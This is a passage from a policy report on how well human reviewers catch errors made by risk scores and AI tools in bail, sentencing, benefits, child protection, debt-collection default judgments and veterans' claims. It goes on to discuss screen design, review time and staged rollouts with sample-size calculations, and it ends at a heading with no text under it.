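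The full trial produced much the same result. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when commissioners saw the score, compared with 58 percent when they didn't. But the share of people arrested for new crimes did not differ significantly between the group with scores (28 percent) and the group without (27 percent). Nor did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

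Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. First, the score predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Second, the type of bail seemed to matter little. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so even perfect advice could have changed few outcomes.

A third possible reason is that judges used the score mainly when they were undecided. The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing where the official called the decision "a close call" and followed the score's recommendation of a signature bond. A score used this way would change few decisions, and mostly ones where the judge saw little difference between the options.

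In January 2020, four years before the final report, the county began printing the score for every eligible defendant in custody, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### Replacing the judge with the score or a language model

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if every decision had followed the recommendation. The trial did not test this, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Across that range, following the recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. The recommendation showed no clear advantage over the judges in identifying people who would commit new crimes.

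Whether that makes the judges better than the recommendation depends on how much each mistake matters. The data favour the judges if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. At lower values, including when the two mistakes count equally, the data are inconclusive. The researchers tried values from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the recommendation.

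However, the comparison partly reflects how strict the formula was. In the cases where judges didn't see the score, the formula recommended cash bail for 344 people and the judges imposed it on 238. A stricter rule will usually produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks people just as well, and the county could have made the formula more lenient without changing the score. The trial therefore gives good reason not to let this formula replace the judges, but it doesn't establish that judges are better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

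The researchers also gave a language model, Llama 3, the same facts about each person that go into the score and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and the researchers had reported this result by October 2024, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The prompt also left out the police account, the lawyers' arguments and any record of how past defendants had behaved. A fair test of a current model would include the whole case file.

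Finally, the researchers concluded that the best way to combine judge and score was to show judges the score only for people with relatively high scores for both missed court dates and new crime who also had a warning of violence. Even this would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

### What set the better bail judges apart

In a large mid-Atlantic US city, judges did much worse against an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a recommendation to release or detain and could depart from it for any reason, which they did in 18 percent of cases. They jailed 12 percent of the people the algorithm would have released and released 54 percent of those it would have detained.

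To control for strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 83 defendants the algorithm rated safest would have missed court or been arrested again. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would match it on this test, so a better or worse result reflects the judge's skill in choosing whom to release. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they used differences between strict and lenient judges, as the New York study did.

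About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent beat it. On average, the choices of those who did worse raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year across the city. An estimated 69 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though that figure is imprecise. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so the difference between the two groups was not just luck.

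The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for people with similar recorded histories. The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings such as a threat to a victim. They also reacted more to unrelated cases, becoming more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

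A court would struggle to identify the better judges from their backgrounds. Years of experience, a law degree and time as a prosecutor didn't predict which judges would beat the algorithm. The only predictor was a career in law enforcement, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to beat the algorithm. A court that wanted to give good judges more freedom to override the algorithm would have to measure their results.

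These judges had little chance to learn anything in person. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. In Dane County, lawyers argued in front of the judge, which may help explain why judges there did better relative to the software. But the scores differed too. The algorithm the city had built from local cases predicted misconduct well, while Dane County's score did not.

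### Virginia sentencing and a laboratory test

Prediction is only part of a sentencing decision. In 2003 Virginia introduced a score to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a study of the results by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Judges often departed from the score's recommendations. Always following them would have meant shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. That estimate is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

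Legislators wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, and the judges' overrides worked against that goal. Someone who cared more about reoffending could conclude that the overrides helped. The pattern of overrides is more troubling, because age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when judges would depart from the advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. The researchers couldn't see everything the judges saw, so this doesn't prove prejudice, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that overrides mainly correct the software's mistakes.

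In a laboratory study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people predicted how defendants would behave. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. In a similar experiment by other researchers, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing advice.

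### Fraud flags, child protection and job centres

There is less evidence from agencies, and none of it comes from a randomised trial. Michigan's MiDAS system gives the most direct comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement. The 93 percent error rate mentioned earlier came from an initial review of fully automated fraud findings. In a later, larger review, the state found that about 85 percent of the fully automated findings were wrong, compared with about 44 percent of those with some human involvement.

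The error rate was therefore about half as high when people were involved. But the state didn't assign cases to people at random, and staff may have received claims with stronger evidence of fraud. "Some part" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to a brief look. More than four in ten of the accusations that people were involved in were still false. An agency that reported only the improvement would leave out that figure, which matters more to claimants.

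A more encouraging result comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, though it concerns child protection, not benefits. Staff who answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect see a score that estimates the risk to the child, and they decide whether to investigate the family. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong information into the tool, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one it should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault to test whether staff noticed.

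Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. This is good evidence that reviewers can catch a miscalculated score, but not that they can do the harder task of recognizing when a correctly calculated score misjudges a particular family.

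In Polish job centres, by contrast, clerks rarely overrode the software. From 2014, it sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using their answers to a standard interview and their registration details. The profile largely determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. They had little time, worried about how supervisors would react and sometimes assumed that the computer was more objective than they were. Poland abandoned the system in 2019 after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

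### Whether officials rely too much on scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from criminal courts does not suggest over-reliance. Judges often override scores, and in Virginia the influence of the recommendations fell over time. This seems at odds with the behavior of the Polish clerks, who accepted nearly everything.

Distinguishing over-reliance from agreement resolves part of the conflict. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output in a case that the person would have decided correctly alone. An override rate can't measure this, because it doesn't show what the person would have done without the software. The mid-Atlantic judges overrode 18 percent of recommendations, but they might still have accepted some bad advice in the other 82 percent. And if the Polish profiles had been accurate, clerks would have had good reason to leave them unchanged. Their record shows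 that they hardly ever changed a profile, but not how many mistakes they let through.

Dane County provides better evidence because the trial hid the score at random. Seeing the score did not move judges' decisions much closer to the recommendations or lead them to impose more unnecessary cash bail, as it would have if they had relied on it heavily. This is reassuring about a simple score in a court where judges had other sources of information, but not about a caseworker who checks fraud flags all day. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review doesn't cover benefits agencies either.

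*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that some judges respond strongly to recommendations. Before June 2011, Kentucky's bail judges could see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. The state then added a recommendation not to require money bail for people at low or moderate risk. The predictions stayed the same, but lenient decisions for these people rose by about 50 percent. Some of the increase occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider risk levels, which a few had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases.

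### Why some people override and others don't

Workload can't be the main reason for the difference between judges and clerks, because the mid-Atlantic judges were at least as rushed as many caseworkers, yet they overrode the algorithm in nearly a fifth of cases. Time pressure may better explain why so many of those overrides were bad. A judge with a few minutes per case is likely to notice an out-of-state address, but may not have time to work out whether it matters. Giving officials more time could therefore improve their overrides without making them more frequent. This is a guess, since none of these studies varied the time available.

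Formal authority to override a recommendation explains even less about how often people do it. Polish job-centre clerks were allowed to change the profile the computer assigned but almost never did. Staff in Allegheny County rejected recommendations even when they needed permission to do so. Independence may matter more, since a job-centre clerk, unlike a judge, has a manager who can ask why she disagreed with the computer.

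The wish to avoid blame gives people a reason to follow advice even when they learn nothing new from it. Albright looked at Kentucky defendants with minor charges and none of the risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low-risk. The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points after the state introduced its recommendations. Albright suggests that a judge who releases someone on official advice can share the blame if that person commits a crime. The study didn't observe judges' motives, but its results are consistent with this explanation. Similarly, a clerk in the Polish job centres who accepted the profile didn't have to explain the decision to a supervisor.

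Incentives such as fear of blame seem to only partly determine how officials respond to a score. When the software marked a person for detention, judges in the mid-Atlantic city released that person more than half the time. They would rarely have done so if fear of blame were their only motive. Some of those judges may have trusted their own judgment more than the algorithm, or thought that following it would jail too many people.

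Whether a reviewer can catch a mistake depends mostly on what information they have. Staff in Allegheny County had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. A Polish clerk had mostly the same answers that the software had used. MiDAS could mislead the people who checked it, because it sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly across three months. Someone who had worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could therefore appear to be hiding wages. An official who saw only the averaged figures would have had good reason to confirm the accusation, but could have cleared the claimant by asking the employer for weekly pay records.

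Extra information helps only if judges use it well. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city received the same kind of report, which included facts the algorithm did not consider, but only about one in ten did better than the algorithm.

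## Whether people catch errors when AI reads the file or drafts the decision

A caseworker can check an AI summary against the case file. If the summary gives 3 March as the day a claimant lost her job, the caseworker can compare that date with the employer's letter. A judge can't check a bail score this way at the hearing, because the event it predicts hasn't happened yet. People should therefore catch more errors in summaries and drafts than in forecasts, as long as they open the documents.

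Omissions are the exception. Suppose that on page 212 of a disability claimant's 300-page file, her doctor writes that she can't sit for more than 20 minutes. If the summary says she can sit for two hours and cites page 40, the caseworker can find the mistake there. But if the summary leaves out page 212, every sentence in it may be true, and the caseworker would have to read the whole file to find the gap. Judges face the same difficulty with AI chronologies.

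### Court orders with invented authorities

In 2025, several American judges issued orders containing invented material, even though a precedent that doesn't exist should be the easiest AI error to catch. Searching for a case in a legal database takes about a minute.

In June, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion quoted passages that weren't in the cases it cited and misstated the outcomes of other cases. In July, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named organisations that weren't parties to the lawsuit and quoted words that weren't in the statute. Both judges withdrew the documents, and in October Senator Chuck Grassley published the judges' letters explaining what had happened.

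In a divorce dispute in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, as American judges often ask the winning side to do. The state's Court of Appeals threw the order out in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) and fined the lawyer $2,500.

| Order | Who prepared the text | What happened to the check | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
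| New Jersey | An intern who used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy | The opinion went out without the usual review | The company's lawyer |
| Mississippi | A law clerk who used Perplexity, an AI search tool | The order went out without the usual review | The state attorney general's office |
| Georgia | The husband's lawyer, apparently with AI | The judge signed without catching the two invented cases | The wife, on appeal |

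Nobody had properly reviewed the drafts in the two federal cases, so they are better evidence that busy offices skip checks than that checks fail. In all three cases, the other side found the mistakes. A benefits claimant without a lawyer is unlikely to look up a precedent, and in many civil cases the other side never appears.

### Four minutes per debt case

When a defendant doesn't answer a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that acquire unpaid debts and sue to collect them. A judgment can let them take money from the debtor's wages, so California requires them to document the balance, the date of the last payment and each change of ownership. If the debtor doesn't respond,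 only the court's staff can notice that a document is missing.

Court staff who review default judgment requests have little time to catch errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case. A file has about 55 pages, and the court sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests a year.

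To find out how many mistakes get through, the researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. A lawyer trained law students to compare each file with the legal requirements. Three students assessed every case independently, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. They found that the court should have:

- refused judgment altogether in 4 percent of cases, for example because the four-year time limit for suing had passed;
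- reduced the amount in 10 percent;
- made the debt buyer correct its papers first in 32 percent.

If 4 percent is typical, the court wrongly enters judgment against about 1,200 people a year. That projection is rough, because 4 percent of 188 is only seven or eight cases. But the court doesn't seem to have been catching most of the bad requests. Half of the audit sample was drawn from all default requests, whatever the court had decided, and the court had granted every request in that half, including six it should have denied.

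### How the Los Angeles tool finds and cites passages

Working with the court's judges and attorneys, Worledge and colleagues built a tool called the Default Assistant to help staff check these files. It breaks the law's requirements into small questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, and handles each question in the same way:

1. Software turns the scanned pages into text and picks out the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to the question.
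2. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotes and tables it needs to answer.
3. A separate program looks for each quote or table in the original file. It replaces the model's copy with the exact original and discards anything it can't find.
4. The model uses the surviving passages to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes a short explanation with citations.

The reviewer can click on a citation to open the original page and then accept or reject the recommendation. The Default Assistant collects the evidence before writing the answer, whereas many AI products look for supporting sources afterwards. Collecting the evidence first makes the model less likely to include something that isn't in the file. A similar check against a database of case law would have caught the invented precedents in Georgia.

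The third step confirms that a passage exists, but not that the tool has found every passage that matters. Suppose a declaration says on page 12 that the debtor last paid in 2022, and an account statement on page 48 shows no payment after 2018. If the software misses page 48, the reviewer sees a genuine quote from page 12 and a recommendation that the debt buyer sued in time. The researchers say the software rarely missed relevant pages in the 20 cases they used to develop it, but a tool can do better on the cases its designers tuned it on than on new ones.

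### The trial with 66 law students

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool. All took an 80-minute course that one of the court's research attorneys had helped design. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and decided whether each file met seven legal requirements.

Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points (6.0 percent) more accurate. They were also 25.9 percent faster, averaging about 37 seconds per requirement instead of about 49. The tool helped most where students had to search many pages for one fact. For example, accuracy on the date of the last payment and the time limit rose from 78 to 88 percent.

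The important measure for the debtor is how often students caught bad paperwork. The table gives approximate numbers of defects, calculated from the study's detection rates. Some defects count more than once because several students reviewed the same case.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
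| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 |

Six of the eight extra catches involved one requirement, that the debt buyer must not ask for more than it claimed in its original complaint. Students with the tool caught one fewer address error, a difference that could easily be chance. Of 11 cases that the court should have refused altogether, students caught eight without the tool and nine with it.

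The tool did more to prevent false alarms. Among cases with no defect serious enough for refusal, students wrongly rejected 18 percent without the tool and 9 percent with it. That reduction saves creditors and the court a lot of needless work, but an agency that wants to protect debtors should look at the detection figures before the overall accuracy.

Students caught most of the tool's mistakes. They relied on it too much in only a few cases for each requirement, and the gains from its good recommendations outweighed this. On most requirements, students with the tool were slightly more accurate than the tool alone. The exception was comparing the request with the complaint, where the tool alone scored 93 percent and students using it scored 91 percent.

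The students differed from court staff, so the tool could help staff more or less than it helped them. The students were new to the work, while staff may have handled hundreds of these cases. They also had more than twice as much time and a checklist that the court doesn't normally use, and they were more willing to reject cases. Since the court had refused none of the cases from its general stream of requests, the tool could improve detection more there than it did in the trial. But staff who used it every day for months might begin to accept its recommendations without checking them. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should help settle this.

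They also tested the tool alone for bias by changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender. Its accuracy hardly changed, which is unsurprising when most questions concern dates and amounts. They didn't test whether addresses or spending patterns affect its recommendations.

### Showing the evidence without the answer

The Los Angeles students saw a recommendation together with the passages behind it, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did so in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked people recruited online to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, chosen quotes, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its work.

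The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was low and its verdict was right only about 60 percent of the time. When the verdict was right, people who saw the fact-checker's search results and quotes without its verdict scored 79.3 percent, against 71.3 percent for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0 percent against 61.5, a difference small enough to be chance.

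People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict scored higher, about 86 percent, when the fact-checker was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. Everyone with AI assistance saw warnings that the tool could be mistaken, but neither these warnings nor an added confidence score solved the problem.

These results depended on people's experience. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of participants, unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75 to 83 percent. Seeing the evidence no longer helped with difficult sentences, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made people less accurate than working alone. A display that helps new caseworkers might therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

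The experiment used short factual sentences, so it's only indirect evidence about benefit files. A caseworker can't use one quote to decide whether a claimant had good cause to quit. Most of the comparisons also cover cases where the AI was unsure. When a tool is nearly always right, as the Default Assistant was on some requirements, its verdict may raise average accuracy even though it misleads people in the few cases where it's wrong.

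*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a different display. For questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers and an explanation of each. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The smaller figure is the relevant one for an agency that relies on reviewers to catch the AI's errors.

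### The veterans' claims summary sheet

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays monthly compensation for injuries and illnesses caused by military service, already uses a summary tool every day. A claims processor called a rater gives each condition a rating from 0 to 100 percent, and the payment depends on that rating. The tool, now called Automated Decision Support, searches the veteran's records and compiles a summary sheet for the rater. It began with high blood pressure claims in December 2021 and now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a news organisation that reports on the military.

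The most detailed public evidence about the tool comes from the VA inspector general's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a review of 60 high blood pressure claims from the first ten months. The summary sheets for 28 of the claims had missing, duplicate or incorrect evidence. The share with these errors was higher in the second half of the sample, after managers said they had improved the search software.

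Two of those claims show how much harder omissions are to catch. In one, the sheet listed a blood pressure reading from 1 January 1902, although the veteran was born in 1959, and presented several oxygen levels as blood pressure. A rater who read the sheet carefully could see that something was wrong. In the other, the sheet listed two readings, one of them high enough for a higher rating. It left out a third reading in the medical records, taken the same day, that wasn't high enough. The rater appears to have relied on the two listed readings and raised the veteran's rating, although only one of the three readings supported the increase.

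Every sheet carried a note that the software didn't search all sources and that the rater must check the rest by hand. Raters told the inspectors there was still a risk that someone would use only the sheet. They also said the sheet helped less than they had expected, because they had to verify what was on it.

VA's internal reviewers did no better than the rater. They reported 100 percent accuracy, even for sheets that the inspectors found deficient. A contractor later examined 37 sheets and found errors on all of them. One manager suggested that the internal reviewers were the wrong people for the job because their expertise wasn't in automation.

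VA has since changed the system, and The War Horse reports that the inspector general accepted the department's progress in December 2025. Complaints have continued. Jason Anderson, a rater who left in May 2025, called the tool "really hit or miss" and said he often had to find what it had overlooked, though it let him process more claims. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that a member of Congress said in July that some employees were still getting incorrect information from claims-processing technology. In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, reported employees' accounts of mistakes by an automated review tool that can delay or deny benefits.

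A senior VA official, asked whether an automated system could deny claims, told lawmakers that "the automation will not make any decisions", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. That statement describes the summary tool. A separate VA system grants some payments to veterans' survivors without human involvement and passes the claims it can't grant to staff. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that the evidence supported most of about 8,100 such grants, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. Many of the defects were omissions.

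For example, most of the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, even when the system had used other documents. At least 7,000 also omitted findings in the survivor's favour, which normally bind whoever handles the claim later. VA's checklist for automated decisions didn't cover either omission, so a reviewer could complete it correctly and find nothing wrong. VA had revised the checklist by July 2026, but in August VA OIG still listed its recommendation to fix the automation as open.

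### Errors from the tool and errors from everything else

The published figures don't support a simple link between the summary tool and the general rise in errors on veterans' claims. VA's accuracy rate for individual medical issues was about 97 percent in the spring of 2022. It fell to a low of 90 percent, according to VA's press secretary, and had recovered to about 94 percent by May 2026, as The War Horse reports. The error rate was then about twice as high as in 2022 but well below its peak. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports a similar trend for whole claims, with 83 percent free of errors, up from about 79 percent in 2024.

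These figures come from VA's own reviews, which may miss many errors. A senior official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that VA uses a limited checklist and that her auditors find a higher error rate. If the checklist doesn't cover the kinds of mistakes the tool makes, accuracy could appear to improve while those mistakes become more common.

Other changes happened at the same time. A 2022 law made millions more veterans eligible, and VA hired thousands of new processors, who needed time to learn the work. Later the department cut staff, required overtime and pressed employees to clear the backlog. Staff told NOTUS that they rush through files because they can lose their jobs for missing a production target. This pressure could cause errors without AI, but it could also make people less likely to check the AI. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, told NOTUS that some staff have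 an incentive to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve."

The 2023 inspection is more useful because it traced individual decisions. Raters got 16 of the 60 claims wrong. The inspectors attributed these errors mainly to unclear guidance, including an email telling raters that a single blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim. VA later re-examined 35 claims that raters had decided on one reading, and 27 needed correction. Even a perfect summary sheet wouldn't have prevented those errors, though managers had issued the guidance as part of the automation project.

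Only 16 decisions were wrong, so at least 12 of the 28 claims with deficient sheets were still decided correctly. The rater may have noticed the problem in some of these claims, and in others the missing fact may not have mattered.

VA could measure the tool's current effect by sampling wrong decisions and recording whether the rater in each case relied on a false entry, missed something the sheet left out, or had all the evidence and misapplied the rules. Better software could fix the first two problems but would do little for the third. Neither VA nor the inspector general has published anything on current claims that makes this distinction, so the share of current errors due to the tool is unknown.

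### What a reviewer's screen should show

A reviewer should be able to see each factual statement next to the supporting passage in the original document. The Default Assistant does this, and students using it worked faster without losing accuracy. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting on the original text cut their time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps the surrounding text in view, so a reader may notice a qualification that a summary would have dropped.

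The screen also needs to show what the tool may have missed. VA's standard warning was of limited use because it was the same on every sheet. A specific warning would be more helpful, such as "46 pages from a private clinic could not be read" or "no records found after June 2024". When the tool proposes a denial, it could run a second search for the evidence most favourable to the claimant and display it. In the earlier example, this might find the doctor's note on page 212, though it could also miss that page again. None of these studies tested this second search.

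Whether to show a recommendation should depend on how reliable the tool is for that question. For simple checks on which it is almost always right, a recommendation can save time. Where its confidence is low, Jain and colleagues' results support showing the evidence alone, or at least having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Practice changed those results, so an agency would need to repeat the test as its staff gain experience.

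Small design choices can also decide cases. In the Los Angeles trial, the website marked any requirement that a student hadn't reached after ten minutes as satisfied. That was reasonable for an experiment, but in a real court it would favour the debt buyer whenever the reviewer ran out of time. A court's system should leave those requirements marked as unchecked until someone reviews them.

### How long a review should take

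A well-designed screen is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to look at it. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) concerns a complaint that a VA employee was "blindly" approving hundreds of disability decisions a day. The complaint wasn't about AI. The employee was supposed to double-check other people's work, but approving 300 decisions in an eight-hour day would leave about a minute and a half for each.

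A fixed quota of cases causes similar trouble because files differ in length. Some veterans' files have thousands of pages, and a rater who reads one properly will fall behind a colleague who trusts the summary. An agency could base the time allowed for each case on the number of pages and the difficulty of the decision, and count opening the source documents as part of the job. It should also avoid turning all the time the tool saves into a higher quota, or reviewers will soon have no more time to check than before.

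Giving reviewers more time may require fewer extra staff than agencies fear. At four minutes each, 30,000 default requests take the Los Angeles court 2,000 hours a year. Ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, a difference of about two full-time attorneys. More time alone wouldn't be enough, since students with up to ten minutes and no AI still missed three of the 11 cases that the court should have refused, and with the tool they missed two.

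## Whether a staged rollout can reveal harm before it spreads

The Los Angeles court's tool made its first mistakes in tests with law students, where they harmed no debtors. An agency can be similarly cautious by introducing a tool in stages: tests on closed cases, shadow running (where the tool's output doesn't affect decisions), limited use in randomly chosen cases, and wider use with written conditions for stopping. Martin and colleagues favour real-world pilots because designers can't easily predict how an AI system will fail. How much harm a pilot reveals depends largely on how many cases the agency has and what it compares the tool with.

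### Closed cases and shadow running

An agency can test a tool on files it has already decided without putting anyone's benefits at risk, and a few hundred files will expose common faults such as misread dates. But a poorly chosen comparison can mislead. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on closed unemployment claims in Colorado. The model suggested points to follow up with the claimant or employer and drafted the questions. Adjudicators rated it highly, and it did much better than the historical record. But adjudicators randomly assigned to work without AI did just as well, in both quality and speed.

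If Colorado had compared the tool only with its old files, it would have credited the AI with an improvement that probably came from the test itself. People may write better questions when they know someone will grade them. The tool's only possible benefit was that adjudicators who used it varied less from one another.

A closed file also contains answers only to the questions someone asked at the time. The Colorado test could be used to grade the AI's questions, but not to find out how claimants would have answered them. The team that built a tool can reasonably decide when to move on from this stage, since the next one doesn't affect claimants either, but someone else should choose the test files and score the results.

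Shadow running means running a tool on live cases while hiding its output from the people who decide them. This shows how the tool handles current forms, bad scans and unusual claims. If the tool and the caseworkers separately decide 1,000 claims and disagree about 80, experts can re-examine those 80 to see who was right, plus a sample of the other 920 in case both made the same mistake. If they find that a caseworker wrongly refused a claim, the agency should reopen it, even though the tool was only on trial.

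Shadow running can't show whether caseworkers will accept bad advice, because they never see the system's advice. The next stage affects real people, so someone who gains nothing from a launch should decide whether to proceed. In a court, that could be a committee of judges, and in a benefits agency, it could be an outside panel with the power to refuse.

### Limited randomised use

At this stage, as in the Dane County trial, staff use the tool in a randomly chosen share of cases and decide the rest as before. This is the first stage that shows what officials do with the output and what then happens to claimants.

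A staged rollout can still miss slow changes, such as reviewers growing careless after a year of mostly correct advice. Staff who handle cases both with and without the AI may also carry habits from one group to the other. An agency can avoid this by randomly assigning whole offices to use the AI or not, but it will then need more cases, because claims within an office tend to be similar.

The main weakness is often the small number of cases. A tool that makes no errors in 300 cases could still have a true error rate of about 1 percent, since a tool with that rate has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting 300 cases in a row right. In an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year, a 1 percent error rate means 1,000 wrong decisions. Errors that affect only a small group are even easier to miss. If a faulty rule affects one claimant in 500, a test of 300 files has a 55 percent chance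 of including no affected claimants.

Comparing two groups takes far more cases. If the rate of wrongful denials is p₁ without the tool and p₂ with it, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The last column of the table applies the formula to a small court that decides 600 requests to waive court fees each year and uses the tool in half of them.

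| Wrongful denials rise from 5 percent to | Cases needed in each group | Time for the small court |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | about 8,200 | 27 years |
| 7 percent | about 2,200 | 7 years |
| 8 percent | about 1,060 | 3.5 years |
| 10 percent | about 430 | 17 months |

If the tool raised the rate of wrongful refusals to 6 percent, the court would expect 18 a year with the tool and 15 without it. A one-year trial would have only about an 8 percent chance of finding a significant difference, so the court should not treat a finding of no significant difference as evidence that the tool is safe. It could pool its results with other courts that use the same tool in the same way, or limit the tool to tasks where an error does little damage.

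Even at a large agency, someone has to establish which denials were wrong, and re-examining 16,400 files at half an hour each would take 8,200 hours.

### Written conditions for stopping

Before wider use begins, the agency should write down which results will make it stop and how it will return to the old process. Otherwise, managers who have already announced the tool will be deciding after a bad month whether the results justify stopping. Martin and colleagues also endorse fixed thresholds for review, because AI systems often get worse as conditions change.

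Suppose 5 percent of denials were wrong under the old process, and the agency re-examines 200 denials a month after the launch. If the error rate hasn't changed, the agency would expect to find about ten errors a month. A rule to stop the rollout at 17 errors would cause a false alarm in about one month in 42 and would detect a doubling of the error rate in about four months out of five. But it would miss a rise to 6 percent in about nine months out of ten, so the agency should also add up the results over several months.

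Some errors justify pausing the tool without statistical evidence. If it ends a family's only income because it misread a common kind of document, the same fault has probably affected other people. A supervisor should be able to switch the tool off that day without asking permission. It should be turned back on only after someone has explained the fault and reopened the affected cases, and whoever authorised the launch has approved. A written condition for pausing is of little use if the agency has already dismissed the people who ran the old process.

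Wider use can reveal rare faults that no pilot was large enough to find, though by then many more people are exposed to them.

### Letting software grant while people refuse

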